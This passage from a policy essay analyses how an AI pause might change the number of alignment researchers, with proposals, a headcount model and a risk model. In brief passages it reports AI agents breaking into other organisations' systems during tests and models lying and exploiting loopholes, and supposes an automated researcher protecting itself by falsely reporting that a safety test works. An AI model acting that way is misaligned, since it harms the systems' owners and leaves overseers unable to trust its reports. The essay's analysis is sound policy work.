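OpenAI, Anthropic and Murati's company are all in San Francisco, so Leike and Schulman could change employers without moving. The reports on the 22 contain no mention of a move abroad. There seem to be no figures on how many alignment researchers change country each year, and figures for all AI specialists would be a poor substitute, because a few hundred alignment researchers would barely affect them. The most recent comparable evidence is the survey described earlier, which showed a growing share of new physics PhDs leaving the United States. Those graduates were looking for a first job, often in universities that had just lost federal money, so experienced staff at a rich AI company would probably be less likely to leave.

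If only the United States paused, a researcher in San Francisco could move to Britain, a second centre with the same working language. Organisations based in Britain, including Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo Research, account for roughly 120 of the 620 or so technical posts in the 2025 count, or about a fifth. The true share is a little lower because some of DeepMind's staff are in California. These organisations could not take everyone, since even the AI Security Institute, the largest single employer in the count, had only about 50 technical staff.

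China is harder to judge because the count missed many of its research groups. A Chinese researcher in California might find work back home with one of those groups, but her American colleagues would probably find it much harder to do the same.

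## What would an AI pause do to the number of alignment researchers?

What a pause stops, and for how long, would determine whether alignment researchers have to look for work in Britain or China, or in another profession. People use "pause" for both a company's halt of a few weeks and a worldwide ban that could last decades.

| Form of pause | Likely length | What alignment staff could still do | Who could still pay them |
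|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts some of its own training | Weeks | Most of their usual work | The company |
| One country limits frontier training | Up to about a year | Study existing models, if the rules leave them enough computing power | Companies that sell access to existing models; donors |
| An international halt that allows safety work | Years, perhaps decades | Study existing models, train small ones, and train larger ones with permission | Companies, donors and governments |
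| An international halt that also bans some research | Years, perhaps decades | Only work that officials have not prohibited | The same funders, but not for prohibited work |

### What the proposals would allow

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the American government. The simplest would make AI companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers and leave idle any they didn't sell. The companies could keep earning money, but their own alignment teams would have no computing power for experiments. A non-profit could still buy access to the models as a customer, so Samir, at his small organisation in Berkeley, might be able to do more research than Irene could inside the company that built the models.

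Under the second option, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. This would be a large expansion for alignment teams, since *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety research normally gets 5%. Companies would have to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions, or donate the computing power to outside non-profits. If a team later broke up, publication would leave a better record of its work. But companies might keep their newest methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

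The third option would let companies use only older AI models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research. The fourth would cap the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors. Neither would directly remove alignment jobs, and the fourth would probably create some, because companies and assessors would both need people who can judge whether a model is safe.

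A national pause would probably be short. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and expects the United States to speed up again before losing its lead. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing progress rather than stopping it. According to Gan's summary, this could give researchers another year or two for alignment work and testing. Alignment staff would stay with their employers and still get new models to study, but less often.

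*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a much longer halt. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. Developers could train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 operations.

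Training runs of up to 10^22 operations would need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much in a week, so a small non-profit could continue many of its experiments. The treaty's technical body could also authorise larger runs for safety evaluations.

The same draft would restrict some research. It covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, and officials would decide which methods to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, publish, teach or supervise prohibited work. These rules could affect alignment research, although the draft isn't aimed at it, because some alignment methods also make models more capable. Irene's tests of existing models would probably remain legal. A colleague inventing a safer way to train models might have to wait for a ruling, because training runs above 10^22 operations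 could use only techniques on an approved list. If officials prohibited her method, she couldn't teach it to students.

Officials might also interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment. Some researchers would dislike this enough to avoid the field. But the tracking would produce employment records, which most of the historical cases lack.

### Why the number might fall

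Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in 2023, and others have since extended the argument. Applied to alignment staff, the argument is that a pause would shrink the field in the countries that adopt it. AI companies would lose revenue and have less money for alignment teams. Without new models, the remaining researchers would learn less and have less reason to stay. And if some countries didn't join the pause, the work would move to them.

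The aerospace layoffs support the step about revenue, since contractors dismissed even very skilled engineers when the government cut its orders. But those contractors had lost their main customer, whereas AI companies could still sell access to existing models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the 2026 accounts of one leading AI company, where at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that company stopped training and could switch all of that computing power to customers, it would have nearly four times as much for serving them.

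An AI company might not find enough buyers for its computing power during a pause, and some of its equipment might be unsuitable. Anthropic has said that it could be left with equipment poorly suited to its needs, but also that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available, so revenue might rise in the first months of a pause. The pessimists' argument is stronger for a pause of several years, because companies would have nothing new to sell and competition would push down the price of old models. Investors who had paid for growth might also mark down the shares that make up part of researchers' pay.

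The loss of new models would matter less at first than the argument implies. American stem-cell biologists could use federal grants only for work on old cell lines, yet their output recovered within a few years, helped by private money for newer lines. Alignment researchers also have plenty left to learn from existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that, despite developers' efforts, current models still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks, and can be tricked into giving harmful answers. A team could work on these problems for years, but it would be harder to know whether its solutions would work on the next generation of models.

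There is more historical evidence that research moves abroad than that researchers do. Countries that tightly restricted research on embryonic stem cells produced unusually few papers on them, yet the American limits led to little or no emigration. When a country restricts a subject, many scientists probably stay and switch to another subject. The MIRI draft seeks worldwide membership and forbids members to host prohibited research, to keep that research from moving abroad.

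### Why the number might rise

Optimists think a pause would free capabilities researchers to work on alignment, reduce the pay alignment researchers could get elsewhere, and persuade governments to spend more on the field. As a result, they expect more people to enter it and fewer to leave.

Many people could switch to alignment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If one in ten switched, those 500 people would nearly double the technical staff in the 2025 count.

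But their employers might assign them to other work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants a slowdown to move talent out of risky automated AI research, partly into developing new applications. Companies would probably like this too, because applications earn money. The shortage of senior supervisors would also limit how many newcomers alignment organisations could take on. Soviet mathematicians who moved to American universities displaced some of the people already there, as the universities had created few new posts. Capabilities researchers could likewise displace some alignment researchers unless somebody paid for more alignment jobs.

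Lower pay elsewhere would help alignment research only if alignment jobs were still funded. Soros's small grants seem to have kept scientists in research mainly outside Moscow, where scientists had few alternatives. The Apollo engineers also had few good alternatives, but nobody was paying them to continue their research, so their poor prospects didn't help the space programme. Under a national pause, pay elsewhere might not fall much, because companies in other countries could still try to hire American staff.

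The record on public money is mixed. California seems to have attracted stem-cell scientists by promising state money, before it had paid out much of it. But Britain took about ten years after the Lighthill report to put large sums into AI again. And no one paid to keep even 100 of the Superconducting Super Collider's specialists together.

Governments that had signed a treaty like MIRI's would have a stronger reason to pay alignment researchers. The draft suggests that they might lift the limits once there was a strong alignment research field with years of demonstrated success. If too many researchers left, that condition would be harder to meet, the halt would last longer, and more researchers might give up. As a model for supporting AI experts who lost their jobs, the draft mentions the programme that paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work.

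Researchers' expectations would depend on how the halt was meant to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. It recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for resuming development. Researchers would then know the minimum wait but not the maximum. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says the research needed before a safe restart could take decades, so a researcher aged 40 at the start of the halt might retire before it ended.

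The pause could also end suddenly. Finke suggests that a country should be able to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. That is enough time to call back a team that had stayed together on other work, but not to train a new one.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and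 security efforts*.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is more than the combined alignment staff of the four big AI companies in the 2025 count. The move supports part of the optimists' case by showing that a company can redirect many engineers quickly. But these engineers went to jobs where their existing skills were immediately useful, and none of that work is alignment research as defined here. To have them study whether models deceive their users, a company would also have had to find them supervisors.

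In late September OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A halt to evaluation affects alignment researchers more directly than a halt to training, because testing models is a large part of their work. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, rather than on a set date.

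These pauses are weak evidence of what would happen over several years. Both companies still had customers and could keep paying salaries, and their staff could expect training to resume. Short gaps in NIH funding did drive people out of laboratories, but those gaps put their pay at risk, which the company pauses did not. A researcher on full pay has little reason to look for another job during a three-week halt, but during a three-year halt her visa or grant might run out, and her closest colleagues might leave.

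### A headcount model

A simple model shows how much the length matters. Suppose a field has N researchers at the start of a year, a share x of them leave during the year, and e new people join. At the end of the year it has

(1 − x) × N + e

researchers. Leaving here means giving up alignment research, whether for a bank, another science or a capabilities team. Someone who continues the work abroad still counts. The table starts with 1,000 researchers and makes three different assumptions about a pause.

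| | Pay and work both continue | Some jobs and projects end | Most jobs and projects end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumed share leaving each year | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Assumed number joining each year | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Researchers after one year | 1,200 | 900 | 620 |
| Researchers after three years | 1,542 | 756 | 255 |
| Original researchers left after three years | 729 | 512 | 216 |

The first two rows are assumptions, not forecasts. The 10% is close to ordinary turnover among new scientists, roughly 7% of whom stop publishing each year. The 40% is a little below the share of the collider laboratory's physicists who found work outside their field, which was estimated at half. The numbers joining are guesses. Applicants already far outnumber jobs, so the number of jobs and supervisors would probably limit how many people could join.

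None of the columns shows the effect of the pause itself, because the number of researchers would have changed anyway. Technical alignment staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is about 26% a year. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would become 1,260 after one year and 2,000 after three without a pause. Even in the most favourable column, the field grows more slowly than that, so an increase between the start and end of the pause would not show that the pause helped recruitment.

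The number of researchers can also stay steady while many of the individuals change. If a field of 1,000 loses 20% of its researchers each year and recruits 200, only 512 of the original researchers remain after three years. If it loses 10% and recruits 100, 729 remain. A funder who cares about tacit knowledge should prefer the lower turnover, even if recruiting is cheaper than persuading people to stay.

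After the first year, the last column is the least reliable because it is based on people leaving at a constant rate. The rate might fall, since those who stay through a bad first year may be the most committed or have the safest jobs. If it fell to 10% after the first year, 540 researchers would remain after three years instead of 255. But if a government kept extending the pause, people who had waited might leave later. One year of data would not be enough to tell which would happen.

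### Lost researchers and outdated knowledge

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models one AI company during the 18 months between the arrival of an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. The model assumes that if the company goes at full speed, there is a 75% chance of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not claim to have estimated it.

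In the model, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 60.2 percentage points, to about 15%, if the company moves its capabilities computing power to safety research. This assumes that everything the company learns about safety still protects people from later, more capable AI. If only half of that knowledge still works after the full rise in capability, the pause cuts the risk by 44.4 points.

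Stronger models might also make safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that half the knowledge is lost and that this productivity triples over the period, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then gains only about three points.

Staff leaving and knowledge failing to carry over to new models are separate problems. A test for deception might stop working on a new model while everyone who designed it is still at the company, or it might keep working long after its inventor has retired. Gan's model includes computing power but not researchers, so it can't be used to predict the effect of departures.

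It does offer a way to get a rough idea, if one assumes that safety knowledge grows more slowly in proportion to the number of people lost. For a 12-month pause with full carry-over, the total danger that remains, H, is

H = 1.386 × e^(−12m) + 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m)) ÷ m

where m is the monthly rate at which safety knowledge grows during the pause, about 0.186 in Gan's scenario. The first part is the danger from later models, which shrinks as knowledge grows. The second is the danger from operating the current model while waiting. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H).

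| Assumption about the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from 75% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full learning rate, all knowledge carries over | 15% | 60 points |
| Full learning rate, half the knowledge carries over | 31% | 44 points |
| Learning rate a fifth lower, all knowledge carries over | 22% | 53 points |
| Learning rate halved, all knowledge carries over | 38% | 37 points |

The first two rows are Gan's results, and the last two apply the formula to a smaller staff. The one-fifth loss is roughly the average shortfall over the first year in the worst column of the headcount model, where the field falls from 1,000 to 620. By this estimate, losing half the researchers at the start of a pause would do somewhat more harm than losing half of what they learned as models improved. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and neither loss removes most of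 the benefit. Staff losses would probably reduce the benefit by less than the table shows if the least productive researchers left, and by more if those who left were the only people who understood a method.

### Could AI systems do the missing work?

Departures would matter less if AI could do the research instead. Automating alignment research is a key aim of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and in August 2026 the company published a paper on automated alignment researchers. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

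In the worst column of the headcount model, 620 of the original 1,000 researchers remain after one year. They could do the work of all 1,000 if AI raised each person's useful output by about 60%. After three years, 255 remain, and each would have to do about four times as much as before. Useful output here means finished work that is correct, since an AI that ran ten times as many experiments would not help if people had no time to check them.

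A pause might also restrict the AI systems that were supposed to fill the gap. If companies had to use all their computing power for outside customers, they couldn't run automated researchers of their own, though a non-profit could pay to use the models that way. Under the nine-month rule, automated researchers would always be older models. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it. Under an international halt, existing models would still be available but would improve much more slowly than without one.

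Scher and colleagues doubt that automating alignment research would make a short pause sufficient. They think the first systems able to do this research might not solve the hardest problems quickly, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. The systems might also have goals of their own. An automated researcher that wanted to protect itself could report that a faulty safety test worked, and a person would have to notice the false report.

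This makes some departures matter less than others. An AI can probably take over more of the work of a junior researcher who mainly writes code and repeats experiments than of a senior researcher who decides which results to believe. A company might therefore lose many junior staff in a short pause without much damage to its research. In a ten-year pause, it would have to replace its senior researchers as they left, either with the juniors it had lost or with newcomers who had learned to check an AI's work without first doing much of that work themselves.
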